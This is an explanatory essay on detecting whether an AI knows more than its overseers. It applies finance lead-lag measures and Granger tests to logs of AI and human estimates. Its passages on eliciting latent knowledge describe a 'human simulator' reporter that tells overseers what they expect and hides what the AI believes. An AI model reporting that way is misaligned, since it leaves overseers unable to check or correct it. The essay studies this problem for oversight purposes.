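# Telling whether an AI knows something its overseers do not, or just reacts faster

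## Three ways an AI can be ahead of its overseers

An AI system that keeps a running estimate of something will sometimes revise it before its overseers revise theirs. The AI may have seen something they haven't, worked out something new from evidence they also hold, or just read the news sooner. AI safety researchers care about the difference because getting an AI to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer is an open problem in their field. Economists have spent decades studying a question that looks similar, namely why one price moves first when the same asset trades in two places.

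Suppose an AI and a team of engineers each keep an estimate of how many years of safe service a road bridge has left. The engineers are the AI's overseers, meaning the people, with their tools, who are responsible for checking the AI. On 1 March both estimates are 30 years. The AI lowers its estimate to 22 on 4 March, and the engineers lower theirs to 22 on 25 March. Each party's dated estimates, in order, make up a belief series. When one series moves first and the other follows, as here, the first has a lead.

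At least three stories fit those dates.

An AI can be ahead of its overseers through private access, which means it has observed something that is not yet in the public record. The public record here means everything the overseers could have read, including material behind the engineers' own login, with the time each item became available. For example, an inspection robot photographed a cracked bearing on 4 March, and only the AI received the pictures until a contractor filed them three weeks later.

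In another, strain readings from the deck have been in the shared archive for years, and the engineers could have opened them at any time. On 4 March the AI finds that the readings, once corrected for temperature, drift as they would if the deck had a fatigue crack. The engineers discover this three weeks later, when one of them also tries the temperature correction. This is better inference, where the AI draws a conclusion from public data that its overseers have not drawn.

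An AI can also be ahead of its overseers because it reacts faster, reaching the same conclusion from the same data sooner. For example, the highways authority might publish an inspection report on the morning of 4 March that gives a crack length, which everyone in the trade converts into years of remaining life with the same formula. The AI reads the report within a minute, but the engineers don't meet until 25 March.

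The public record up to time $t$ is $P_t$, and $X_t$ is whatever the AI has observed outside it. The AI's estimate is $A_t = f(P_t, X_t)$ and the overseers' is $O_t = g(P_{t-d})$. The functions $f$ and $g$ turn evidence into years, and $d$ is the overseers' delay. Under private access, $X_t$ contains something relevant to the answer. Under better inference, $f$ gets more out of the same record than $g$ does. Under pure faster reaction, $X_t$ is empty, $f$ and $g$ agree, and $d$ is greater than zero. Real leads can mix all three, and the dates alone are not enough to separate them.

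### What the engineers should do

If the AI is merely faster, it has no extra knowledge for the engineers to extract. They will reach the same estimate of 22 years when they read the report. If a three-week delay is dangerous, they can read reports sooner, or let a sudden drop in the AI's estimate trigger a temporary weight limit. But they shouldn't start deferring to the AI about bridges, since its speed is no evidence of better judgement.

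If the AI has private access, the engineers should get the photographs. Once the photographs are in the archive, the engineers can assess them with their own methods and need to trust only that the photographs are genuine. They might also ask why the robot's feed bypassed them. Waiting is a bad policy because the contractor might never have filed anything.

Private access can cause harm even when nobody intends it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a human who privately knows what she wants and an AI that privately knows how good its proposed action is, as when a robot has inspected a site that its supervisor cannot assess. Tong finds a region of avoidable harm in which the AI knows that the action is harmful and that a shutdown would help, but the human relies on her prior beliefs and does not step in. Tong attributes the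 loss to the human having no reason to believe what the AI communicates. So when an AI has private access, its overseers need a way to verify what it observed, as well as a channel through which it can report.

Better inference is the most awkward of the three, because the engineers already have the files and there is no further document to ask for. They need the AI's argument in a form they can check or, failing that, a track record long enough to rely on. More sensors and more disclosure won't obviously help. Waiting won't obviously help either, because the engineers may go another ten years without trying the temperature correction.

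### Neptune, a drone and the internet's cryptography

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal diagrams to distinguish seeing more from inferring better. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and into each decision from everything the decider can directly observe. Anything with no arrow into the decision is latent for that decider, so the same thing can be latent for one party and observable for another.

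Their example of the latter is Neptune. The planet is too faint for the naked eye, and astronomers had inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. On the night of 22–23 September 1846 Johann Gottfried Galle pointed a Fraunhofer telescope at the sky and saw it, about a degree from where the calculations had put it. In the diagram, the telescope adds one arrow into Galle's decision. That is private access, and it lasted until other people looked through telescopes too. (The story has a case of better inference inside it as well. Before Galle looked, the people who had done the calculation were ahead of everyone who had only the observations of Uranus.)

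The other example is a drone with a camera and a LiDAR sensor, which measures distance with laser pulses. Both feeds go to a human and to the AI that flies the drone. The human can't interpret the LiDAR points. The AI receives the same data but has a better model of how objects produce LiDAR points, so it has a much better idea of the size and shape of nearby objects. Giving the human more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

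This scheme does not cover faster reaction. Friedl and colleagues compare what two parties can observe when they decide, but not how long each takes to read it. In a footnote, they also exclude an AI that gets ahead of its overseers through computation alone. They assume everyone makes the best possible use of the model they have.

That footnote now looks important. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models at each company had independently turned up flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical and, according to the statement, "have always existed". They do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Three days earlier, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other US agencies had described discoveries that affect "some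 cryptography currently in use" but pose no immediate and widespread threat. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reported that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

Nobody has named the algorithms, but standards bodies publish nearly all widely used algorithms in full. If these are among them, this is a nearly pure case of better inference. Every cryptographer had the relevant facts and could have found the flaw at any time since the algorithms were published, without making any new observations.

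In this example, the models were ahead of the world's cryptographers rather than their own overseers, since the companies' researchers ran the tests and had the results. The kind of advantage also depends on who is behind. The companies are withholding their methods, and the British agency learned of the discovery through classified channels. For a bank's security team, the situation is now closer to private access, because a document exists that would settle the matter and they can't read it. The companies are also withholding the exact discovery dates, so no outsider can work out how long the lead was.

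Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a version of the cipher AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. This was also better inference. In this case, though, Anthropic published the findings in July, and outside cryptographers could then catch up by reading them.

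### Asymmetric understanding

If the human with the drone would understand the LiDAR points once someone explained them, the remedy is an explanation. If the human still wouldn't understand them, the remedy is something harder. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, calls this harder case asymmetric understanding and distinguishes it from asymmetric information, which economists have long studied.

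Under asymmetric information, the parties share the same concepts, but one of them has more information. Two bond traders may disagree about whether the next interest-rate move will be a hike because they have seen different evidence, but each knows what the other means by a hike. Disclosure, monitoring and contracts can all narrow this kind of gap. Under asymmetric understanding, the concepts themselves differ. An AI may act on a learned representation that its human overseer cannot fully translate into her own concepts, so monitoring gives her observations that she can't interpret.

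Under Brunnermeier's fairly demanding definition, an agent understands something, relative to a question, if no deeper correct model would change the agent's answer by more than a set tolerance under any intervention the question covers. Engineers who say that doubling the lorry traffic would shorten the bridge's life by five years understand that question if a complete knowledge of metallurgy would leave their estimate roughly the same. Understanding between two parties is asymmetric when one understands how the other will respond to the relevant situations, while the other's best model of the first is systematically wrong.

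The usual example is the thirty-seventh move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Professional commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it contributed significantly to AlphaGo's win. Brunnermeier notes that the asymmetry between the program and the commentators disappeared once they understood the logic of the move.

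Private access is ordinary asymmetric information. Better inference may or may not involve asymmetric understanding. The engineers will understand the temperature correction as soon as they see it, so they share the AI's understanding but have not reasoned as far. Brunnermeier describes players who merely reason more steps ahead than their opponents as a case of "asymmetric thinking under symmetric understanding". It is less clear that any explanation would enable overseers to understand the LiDAR points.

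This can also make it harder to learn from an AI's estimates. People can infer information from a market price only because they have some idea of how other people's information affects it. Brunnermeier argues that they can no longer do so when opaque models do the trading. The engineers have the same trouble when an estimate falls by eight years in an afternoon, because the cause could be a crack, a new traffic forecast or a software fault. Brunnermeier presents the market case as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and Move 37 suggests a milder one, in which people catch up. But they knew the rules of Go and caught up after the game had shown the move to be good, whereas engineers have to wait longer to find out whether an estimate about a bridge was right.

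### Two literatures on the same gap

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it believes about things its overseers cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with the example of an AI that operates the machinery guarding a diamond in a vault. The AI picks its actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show. Some sequences of actions are too complicated for a human to follow, and one of them might let the diamond go while the camera shows it still in place. The prediction model must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the picture. So the developers train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using cases simple enough for humans to be sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well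 on those cases. A direct translator reports the AI's own beliefs, while a human simulator reports what the overseers would conclude from the video and the list of actions. They give different answers only where the video would fool the humans, which is where the answer matters. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest AI. The humans in this example see the same video and list of actions as the AI, so the AI is ahead because of better inference, and Christiano and colleagues are therefore unwilling to rely on extra cameras.

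Finance researchers work from the outside, using only numbers and times. The same share may trade on two exchanges, or a stock index may have a futures contract alongside it. Both prices refer to one underlying value, and traders keep them close together by buying where the price is low and selling where it is high. Price discovery is the process by which news about that value gets into the prices. Economists usually ask which market's price reflects the news first. People typically say that this market dominates price discovery, as Putniņš (2013) observes in *What do price discovery metrics really measure?* Of the several statistics economists use for this, the best known are the information share and the component share. Putniņš also examines a third, the information leadership share, which combines the other two to identify which market moves first.

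The same calculation can be applied to AI oversight, with the two belief series replacing the two prices and the bridge's true remaining life replacing the asset's true value. This is attractive because it needs only a log of dated estimates. It doesn't require access to the AI's internals, a theory of how the AI thinks, or an overseer who can check the answer. ELK always seems to lack such an overseer.

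Finance has also met the confusion between seeing more and thinking better. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, imagines one investor who visits a supplier and discovers unexpectedly strong orders, and another who uses a powerful AI model to find a subtle pattern in reports that anyone can download. Both may trade at a profit and move the same share price, but only the first has added an observation to what the published record contained. Shimao separates the two contributions with an identity from information theory:

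$$I(\theta; p \mid F) = I(\theta; p \mid U) + \big[\, I(\theta; U \mid F) - I(\theta; U \mid F, p) \,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the economic condition that investors want to know, $p$ is the price, and $I$ measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. $F$ is what a modest algorithm can extract from the public record, and $U$, which includes $F$, is what a stronger one can extract from the same record. The left side is what someone with modest tools learns from the price. The first term on the right is what the price would still teach a person who had already done all the stronger analysis, and that includes other people's private observations. The bracket is analysis of public data that the price passes along. (It can be negative, so the two terms are not quite shares of a whole.)

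Let $p$ be the AI's estimate, $\theta$ the bridge's remaining life, and $F$ what the engineers have worked out for themselves. The first term then measures the AI's private access, and the bracket measures its better inference. The bracket also includes any advantage from speed. On 4 March the engineers have not opened the inspection report, so their $F$ is smaller than it will be on the 25th. The formula does not distinguish an unread report from a conclusion that nobody has drawn. The terms also cannot be computed from the two belief series, because neither contains $U$.

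Shimao's results also suggest that the reasons for a lead can shift as models improve. In a simulated market, as advanced AI spread, the information that prices revealed beyond what advanced analysis of public data could provide fell by about 13 percent, while the information that a less capable observer gained from prices rose by about 36 percent. A trader who can already infer likely sales from published reports has less use for a tip from a supplier. Shimao found a small effect in the same direction with real language models. In 50 cases that included past market returns, the models received identical financial data and the same hypothetical private estimate of a company's earnings. GPT-6.1 Sol moved its forecast about 6 percent less in response to the estimate than the older GPT-5.2 did. If that carries over to oversight, an AI could keep the same measured lead over its engineers from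 one version to the next while relying less on information only it has seen and more on conclusions only it has reached, which would make the lead harder to check.

### Where the analogy is loose

Overseers do not work like a market. When one exchange lags another, traders can make money by closing the gap, so it tends to close, but nobody makes money when the engineers revise their estimate. The engineers may stay at 30 years because their committee meets monthly, because a lower number would force an expensive closure, or because they have looked at the AI's estimate and think it is wrong. A market price also pools the judgement of many people with money at stake, whereas the engineers' number may come from one spreadsheet.

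A trader who learns something has a reason to trade on it, and the trade affects the price, but an AI can hold information that never affects its published estimate. The worrying case is the human simulator, an AI that reports what its overseers would conclude. Its published estimates track their beliefs, so there is no lead to measure however much the AI knows. Although a lead is a reason to look for an advantage, the absence of one is therefore poor evidence that the AI has no advantage.

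An AI can also have a lead without any knowledge. If the engineers can see the AI's estimate, they may follow it out of deference, and the two series of estimates will look the same as if the AI had found a crack.

No published study appears to apply these measures to an AI and its overseers. The nearest, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), analysed 390,447 chat messages from nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. It built on Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what the other's own past gives. In its model, each delusional message influences later messages, and that influence fades with time. The model fitted far worse without the path from chatbot to human. The humans' messages had a stronger initial effect on the chatbots (a coefficient of 5.68, against 1.25 in the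 other direction), but the chatbots' influence on the humans lasted longer, with a half-life of 0.81 turns against 0.46. These results measure influence, and because the beliefs were delusions, one party was influencing the other with no knowledge to pass on, which is a severe form of the deference problem.

Other related papers each lack something needed to test whether an AI's beliefs change before its overseers' do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tests whether human forecasts moved towards a language model's on 179 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared. The model made its forecasts in 2025, after the fact, so there is no series of model forecasts from the time to compare with the human ones. In *LLM as a Risk Manager* (2026), the Granger tests run between pairs of prediction markets, and the language model only ranks the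 pairs by plausibility. The regressions in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) address whether a model's forecast adds anything to a market price, but not which moved first. Finance has an older literature on trading algorithms, including the work on high-frequency trading and price discovery cited in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), but these algorithms compete with human traders, and neither side has the job of checking the other. The case for using these measures in oversight therefore rests on their use in finance, and nobody has yet tried them on a real pair of belief series from an AI and its overseers.

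## Recording who changes their mind first: lead-lag estimates and Granger tests

Financial exchanges timestamp every price, so anyone can download the record and check which of two markets moves first. There is no such record of when an AI and its overseers change their minds unless someone sets one up, and several choices about how to do so can make one side appear to lead when it doesn't, or hide a real lead.

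### Setting up the log

The result of a lead-lag test depends on whose estimate counts as the overseers'. Suppose the AI lowers its estimate for a bridge a week before a duty engineer who opens the file only on Fridays. One of her colleagues may already have known the reason for lowering it. The fair comparison is with the best estimate the overseers could produce as a team, given their modelling software and time to read. Convening the team every morning for one bridge would be too expensive, so a workable compromise is to log the duty engineer's estimate daily and the full team's on randomly chosen dates. If the AI leads the duty engineer but not the team, the authority has a staffing problem, so the lead worth investigating is one over the team.

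The engineers may use the AI itself as one of their tools, in which case their estimate already reflects the AI's. They should therefore record their own estimate before they see the AI's. If they record a second estimate afterward, the difference between the two roughly measures how far they defer to the AI.

Both parties also act on beliefs they never report. An AI that publishes an estimate of 30 years but has stopped routing heavy lorries over the bridge has changed its mind about something. A human simulator's reports would look the same whether or not it knew about the crack, so where an AI takes actions, they may be the better record. But actions are harder to interpret, since the lorries may have moved because of roadworks, and the engineers may impose a weight limit because a lawyer told them to. Actions also change in steps, so a belief that slides from 30 years to 23 may not affect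 them until it crosses some threshold. Both reports and actions are worth logging, but if an analyst compares the AI's reports with the engineers' weight limits, the AI will appear to lead mostly because the weight limits change only at a threshold.

When an estimate is a probability $p$, such as the chance that the bridge will have to close within five years, analysts usually convert it to log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. A move from 50 to 51 percent is then a change of 0.04, while a move from 98 to 99 percent is a change of 0.70. The larger value makes sense because going from 98 to 99 percent halves the chance that the bridge stays open. Answers of exactly 0 or 100 percent have infinite log-odds, so analysts have to cap the log-odds, and the choice of cap matters if many answers are near 0 or 100 percent.

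The timestamps for the AI and the engineers have to refer to the same kind of event. If the engineers settle on 22 years on a Friday and a secretary files the minutes on Monday, an analyst who uses the filing date overstates the AI's lead by three days. A language model may give a different answer each time someone asks, so it is better to ask several times and average the answers. The log should also note the model version, because an estimate that jumps on the day of an upgrade probably reflects the upgrade rather than new information about the bridge.

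The AI and its overseers should generally answer on the same schedule, at intervals clearly shorter than the shortest lead worth detecting, so a monthly log is too infrequent for a lead of three weeks.

### Sliding one series along the other

The simplest way to look for a lead is to slide one series along the other and see where they match best. Let $a_t$ be the AI's revision on day $t$, meaning the change in its estimate since the day before, and let $o_t$ be the overseers' revision. The lagged cross-correlation is

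$$\rho(\ell) = \mathrm{corr}(a_t,\; o_{t+\ell})$$

and a peak at $\ell = 21$ means that the engineers' revisions most resemble the AI's revisions of three weeks earlier. The calculation uses revisions because two estimates that both drift downwards as a bridge ages will correlate at every lag, whoever moves first.

This works if both series have an entry for every day. Real logs have gaps, and the usual fix is to carry the last answer forward until a new one arrives. This can create a false lead, as Huth and Abergel (2012) showed with simulated prices in *High Frequency Lead/lag Relationships Empirical facts*. They generated two random series with a correlation of 0.8 and no delay in either direction, then observed each at random times. When they carried the last price forward, the series they observed more often always seemed to lead, and the false lead grew as the difference between the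 observation frequencies increased. For the same reason, an AI that answers hourly would seem to lead engineers who answer weekly.

The Hayashi-Yoshida estimator avoids this by never filling a gap. It keeps each revision together with the interval over which it happened, multiplies every AI revision by every overseer revision whose interval overlaps with it, and adds up the products:

$$\hat\rho(\ell) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r^A_i \, r^O_j \, \mathbb{1}\big\{(t_{i-1}, t_i] \cap (s_{j-1}-\ell,\; s_j-\ell] \neq \emptyset\big\}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r^A_i)^2 \, \sum_j (r^O_j)^2}}$$

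Here $r^A_i$ is the AI's revision between its answers at times $t_{i-1}$ and $t_i$, and $r^O_j$ is the overseers' revision between $s_{j-1}$ and $s_j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two intervals overlap and 0 otherwise. To test a lead of $\ell$ days, the analyst moves all the overseers' timestamps back by $\ell$ and recomputes the estimate. Suppose the AI revised between 1 and 4 March and the engineers between 8 and 29 March. At $\ell = 0$ the intervals don't overlap, so the pair contributes nothing. At $\ell = 7$ the engineers' interval becomes 1 to 22 March, which overlaps the AI's, so the product of the two revisions is included. In Huth and Abergel's simulation this estimator produced no false lead, however unequal the two frequencies were.

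The estimator assumes that observation times are unrelated to the values observed. Oversight can violate this assumption, because engineers tend to meet when something has happened to the bridge. Choosing the observation dates at random helps.

The estimator also removes the delay between the engineers' updates, which an authority may want to keep. Suppose the engineers meet once a month and catch up completely each time. Between meetings their official estimate is about two weeks out of date on average, and lorries cross the bridge based on that estimate. The estimator pairs each monthly revision with all of the AI's revisions from the same month, so it yields no lead. That is the right answer to whether the engineers are behind when they meet, but the carried-forward estimate is the right one for measuring how long a dangerous bridge stays open, because it includes the delay between meetings.

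*Estimation of the lead-lag parameter from non-synchronous data* (Hoffmann, Rosenbaum and Yoshida, 2013) defines the lead as the time shift that best aligns the two series. It estimates the lead by trying different shifts and keeping the one that scores best on a modified Hayashi-Yoshida measure. The paper proves that this estimate converges to the true shift, at a rate that depends on how sparse the observations are. If a log's entries are a month apart, even a good estimator can therefore measure the lead only roughly.

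The AI may also lead at one time scale and its overseers at another. Hayashi and Koike (2018), in *Multi-scale analysis of lead-lag relationships in high-frequency financial markets*, start from the idea that traders with different horizons affect prices at different time scales, and they estimate a separate delay for each scale. Similarly, the AI might respond to every inspection report hours before the engineers do, while the engineers are first to notice over several months that a whole class of bridges is ageing badly. A single cross-correlation would mix these leads together, and the AI's many small, quick revisions might well dominate the result.

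### Liquid assets tend to lead

Huth and Abergel then applied the estimator to three months of trading in 2010, mainly in the stocks of the French CAC 40 index and the future on that index. For each pair of assets they computed a lead/lag ratio, which is the sum of the squared correlations at lags where one asset leads, divided by the same sum at lags where the other leads. A ratio of 1 means that neither leads. The future led shares in the oil company Total by an average of 0.6 seconds, with a ratio of 2.12. As a check, they generated artificial prices with no lead and sampled them at the real trading times, and the ratio was 1.

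They then looked at all 820 pairs among the stocks and the future, and found that liquid assets, which people can trade quickly and cheaply, tend to lead. The leader traded more often in 87 percent of pairs, had the larger average trade in 77 percent, and had the narrower gap between buying and selling prices in 71 percent. The size of the minimum price step made almost no difference.

The future can lead the stocks even if its traders know no more than the stock traders, because it is the quickest place to act on news about French companies in general. An AI that can easily revise its estimate every minute resembles the future, and a committee that needs a quorum resembles an illiquid stock, so we should expect the AI to lead even if it knows nothing special. Nestlé was an exception in the Swiss data. Its shares led the future on the Swiss index by about 17 seconds, even though the future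 traded more than twice as often. Huth and Abergel suggest that this is because Nestlé made up about a quarter of the index. Traders with news about Nestlé presumably traded Nestlé's own shares, and the index followed. Reaction speed is less likely to explain a lead by the slower party, so if the committee ever leads the AI, it is worth asking what information the committee has.

The leads were stronger for large price moves than for small ones, which suggests paying most attention to the big revisions in a belief log. The future's lead over the stocks shortened at 14:30 and 16:00 Paris time, when American economic figures came out, presumably because everyone was watching for the same number.

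A lead can be real but not useful. Huth and Abergel correctly predicted the direction of the follower's next price move about 60 percent of the time using only the leader's past prices. A simple strategy that traded on these predictions would have lost money because the gap between buying and selling prices was larger than the predicted gain.

### The Granger test

A cross-correlation does not by itself control for the follower's own habits. If the engineers spread every revision over three meetings to avoid alarming anyone, each change predicts the next, and some of the AI's apparent predictive power may come from the engineers' own earlier changes. The Granger test controls for this by including the engineers' past changes in the prediction. The economist Clive Granger formalised the test in 1969, from an idea of the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

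The analyst fits two regressions to the overseers' revisions. The short one uses only their own last $p$ revisions:

$$o_t = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \beta_k\, o_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t$$

The long one adds the AI's last $p$ revisions:

$$o_t = \alpha' + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \beta'_k\, o_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \gamma_k\, a_{t-k} + \eta_t$$

If the AI's past is useless, every $\gamma_k$ is zero. The long regression will still fit slightly better, because extra terms always soak up some noise, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce. With $n$ usable days, and with $\mathrm{RSS}$ for the sum of squared errors that each regression leaves, the statistic is

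$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{RSS}_{\text{short}} - \mathrm{RSS}_{\text{long}})/p}{\mathrm{RSS}_{\text{long}}/(n - 2p - 1)}$$

If the AI's past values do not improve the prediction, $F$ approximately follows an F-distribution with $p$ and $n-2p-1$ degrees of freedom, and values far above 1 are rare. The analyst then swaps the two series and runs the test again. Both directions can be significant, for instance if the AI and the engineers read each other's reports.

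A significant $F$ shows that there is a lead but is a poor guide to its size, since it grows with the length of the log. For size, the usual measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two prediction-error variances, which the econometrician John Geweke introduced:

$$\mathcal{F}_{A \to O} = \ln \frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon_t)}{\mathrm{var}(\eta_t)}$$

It is zero when the AI's past adds nothing.

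If the number of lags $p$ is smaller than the true delay, the test can miss the lead completely, but every unnecessary lag uses up data. A common solution is to pick the $p$ that minimises the Bayesian information criterion, $n \ln(\mathrm{RSS}/n) + k \ln n$, where $k$ is the number of coefficients in the long regression. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with each added coefficient.

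The regressions also assume that the series are stationary, which roughly means that their average and variability don't change over time. Estimates that wander usually fail this condition, and revisions usually pass. (If the two estimates wander but stay tied to each other, which is cointegration, a regression on revisions alone leaves out the pull of the gap between them.)

### A lead made entirely of public news

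Suppose that news about the bridge arrives every day in a public archive. Call the day's news $u_t$, with variance 1, and let each day's news be independent of the last. The AI takes one day to work it into its estimate and the engineers take three. Each party also adds noise of its own, with variance 1:

$$a_t = u_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad o_t = u_{t-3} + f_t$$

The AI has neither private access nor better inference here. It is just two days faster.

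The AI's revision from two days ago is $a_{t-2} = u_{t-3} + e_{t-2}$, which contains the same piece of news as the engineers' revision today. The covariance between the two is therefore 1. Each has variance 2, so the correlation is 1/2, and the AI's earlier revision explains a quarter of the variance of the engineers' revisions. The engineers' own past revisions explain none of it, because each day's news is unrelated to earlier news. The error variance thus falls from 2 in the short regression to 1.5 in the long one, and Geweke's measure is $\ln(4/3)$, or about 0.29. With 200 days of data and three lags, $F$ is about 21, well above the threshold of about 2.7 for significance at the usual 5 percent level.

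The engineers' past revisions do not help predict the AI's revisions, because the AI's revision today reflects yesterday's news, while the newest item in the engineers' past revisions is four days old. An analyst would also expect this perfectly one-way result if the AI had a secret source.

The example also shows why the choice of lags matters. With $p = 1$, the long regression contains only $a_{t-1}$, which carries the news from two days ago. The engineers haven't reacted to that news yet, so the test would find no lead. With 200 days of data, the information criterion would easily favor two lags over one, because the better fit improves the score by about 58 points and the penalty for the two extra coefficients is about 11.

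The lead is real in the sense that what the AI thought on Tuesday helps predict what the engineers will think on Thursday. But the engineers would still have revised on Thursday if somebody had switched the AI off on Monday. An analyst who had the dated archive could add $u_{t-3}$ to the regression, and the AI's past views would then add nothing to the prediction.

### Correcting for a hidden common cause

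In the worked example, the news is a common cause that the regression leaves out. Granger recognized this problem from the start. Under his definition, one series causes another only if it improves a prediction of the other that already uses "all other information in the universe", which no real dataset contains.

*A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (Arai, 2019) examines when hidden common inputs produce false leads, using simulated pairs of series that had no effect on each other but shared part of their random shocks. When the shared shock reached both series at the same time, the Granger statistic gave no false lead. When it reached one series a step later than the other, false leads were common even with 75 observations, and with a long enough series the ordinary test was certain to produce one. More data does not protect against this false positive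 as it normally would, because the delayed shock is a real pattern that becomes clearer with more observations. An authority that doubts such a result and logs for another five years will therefore end up more confident of the wrong conclusion.

Arai also proposes a correction. It estimates the surprise in the leader's series, meaning the part that the leader's own past did not predict, and gives the surprise its own term in the follower's regression. In the letters used above, and with one lag, the model is

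$$o_t = \beta\, o_{t-1} + \gamma\, a_{t-1} + \eta\, \xi_{t-1} + \omega_t, \qquad a_t = b\, a_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is the surprise in the AI's series and $\omega_t$ is leftover noise. A shared shock shows up in $\eta$, and a genuine effect of the AI on the engineers shows up in $\gamma$. In the simulations this removed the false leads in long series, at the price of missing more of the true ones in short series. It assumes that influence runs in one direction only, and it does not handle hidden causes that are themselves correlated over time.

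The correction fails for a good forecaster's revisions. It separates $\gamma$ from $\eta$ only if the AI's revisions are partly predictable from their own past, so that $a_{t-1}$ and $\xi_{t-1}$ differ. But a forecaster who can predict her next revision should make it now, so a well-calibrated AI's revisions can't be predicted from its earlier ones. Then $b = 0$ and $a_{t-1}$ equals $\xi_{t-1}$, so no amount of data can separate their effects. This is true of the AI in the worked example.

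Another test is to reverse the order of the days. If the AI really leads, the engineers should seem to lead in the reversed series. Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015), in *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality*, define the net lead as Geweke's measure in one direction minus the same measure in the other. They compute it for the original series and subtract the net lead in the reversed series. They prove that the sign of the result gives the true direction of influence for linear systems with influence in one direction only and uncorrelated random shocks.

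The reversed test is good at ruling out false leads caused by mixing. Suppose the AI and the engineers both blend a traffic count and a corrosion survey into their estimates, in different proportions and with no delay. Each series then helps predict the other, and the ordinary test can find a lead in both directions. But a blend of independent signals has the same correlations forwards and backwards, so the subtraction leaves zero. In simulations by Winkler and colleagues, the ordinary test found many false leads in such blends, while the reversed test found almost none.

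The reversed test also picked out the true driver in a simulation where one series drove the other but the analyst saw the driver only through noise. The follower contained a later but cleaner version of the same signal, so its past helped to predict the driver, and the ordinary test got the direction wrong. The same error could arise when comparing a jumpy AI with a careful committee.

The reversed test can't rule out a hidden common cause. Winkler and colleagues simulated one, and the false leads remained. Reversing the data in the worked example puts the engineers' revisions two days before the AI's. The AI's net lead of 0.29 becomes a net lead of 0.29 for the engineers, and the subtraction gives 0.58 in the AI's favour. The lead passes the test as well as any lead could, because the test detects only a direction in time, and news that reaches one party before the other has one.

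*From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026), a tutorial from November 2026, reviews the current state of the field. Its running example has the same structure as the bridge. Breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure, so an analyst who measures only those two may conclude that one drives the other. Most methods in use, including recent ones for large nonlinear systems, assume that the analyst has measured every relevant driver. Two exceptions, tsFCI and LPCMCI, can flag a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause, but they don't recover the hidden series or identify what it is connected to. For an AI and its overseers, such a flag would indicate only that something missing from both series may be moving both.

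Elvira prefers to model the hidden process as a set of unobserved states that change over time and produce the measurements. This can remove false links if the model is right. But when there are more hidden states than measured series, many different models fit the data equally well, and the analyst has to choose among them using outside knowledge, such as which connections are physically impossible. Two belief series have this problem when they are driven by a stream of news and by each party's own thinking.

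The tutorial also distinguishes common causes from mediators, and an overseer should too. Suppose the AI's estimate alarms a contractor, who then telephones the engineers. The contractor is missing from the log, as the news archive was, but here the AI does affect the engineers indirectly. The test gives the same result in both cases. Someone can tell them apart by altering the AI's published estimate, which changes the engineers' estimate only if there is a mediator.

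### Asking too seldom

Even a real lead can disappear if the log is too coarse. Suppose the AI and the engineers in the worked example record their estimates only once a week, with the engineers still two days behind. Each of the engineers' weekly revisions reflects seven days of news. The AI's revision for the same week already includes five of those days, and its revision for the week before includes the other two. Most of the relationship therefore appears as a same-week correlation, which doesn't show who revised first. The AI's past revisions now explain about 2 percent of the variance of the engineers' revisions, down from 25 percent. Two hundred daily records would put the lead beyond doubt, but two hundred weekly records, which take nearly four years to collect, would give only a roughly 60 percent chance of a significant result.

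Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, worked out how the sampling interval affects a Granger test in a model where one signal drives another after a delay of 30 milliseconds. Once the interval exceeded the delay, the measured effect decayed exponentially and the test soon became useless. Detection was also poor in a "black spot" just under the delay, though it recovered at slightly longer intervals. The best interval was well below the delay. Sampling very fast also hurt detection, because each step contained almost no new effect and the regression needed more lags to span the delay (roughly the delay divided by the interval).

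Their model is about as simple as possible, and they warn against applying its details to real brains. The same caution applies to committees, but the broad lesson still fits the bridge, where the lead was three weeks. Monthly meetings are past the point where detection collapses, and meetings every 18 days might fall in the black spot. Collecting answers once or twice a week would be a sensible start.

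Coarse sampling can also create false leads, depending on the system. Barnett and Seth found none in their two-signal model at any sampling interval, though they cite extensive econometrics research showing that false leads can occur in general. Winkler and colleagues thinned out simulated series in two separate ways, by skipping points and by averaging them. The net and time-reversed tests produced no false leads, and the ordinary test was less robust. An overseer with only a coarse log should therefore prefer one of the net versions.

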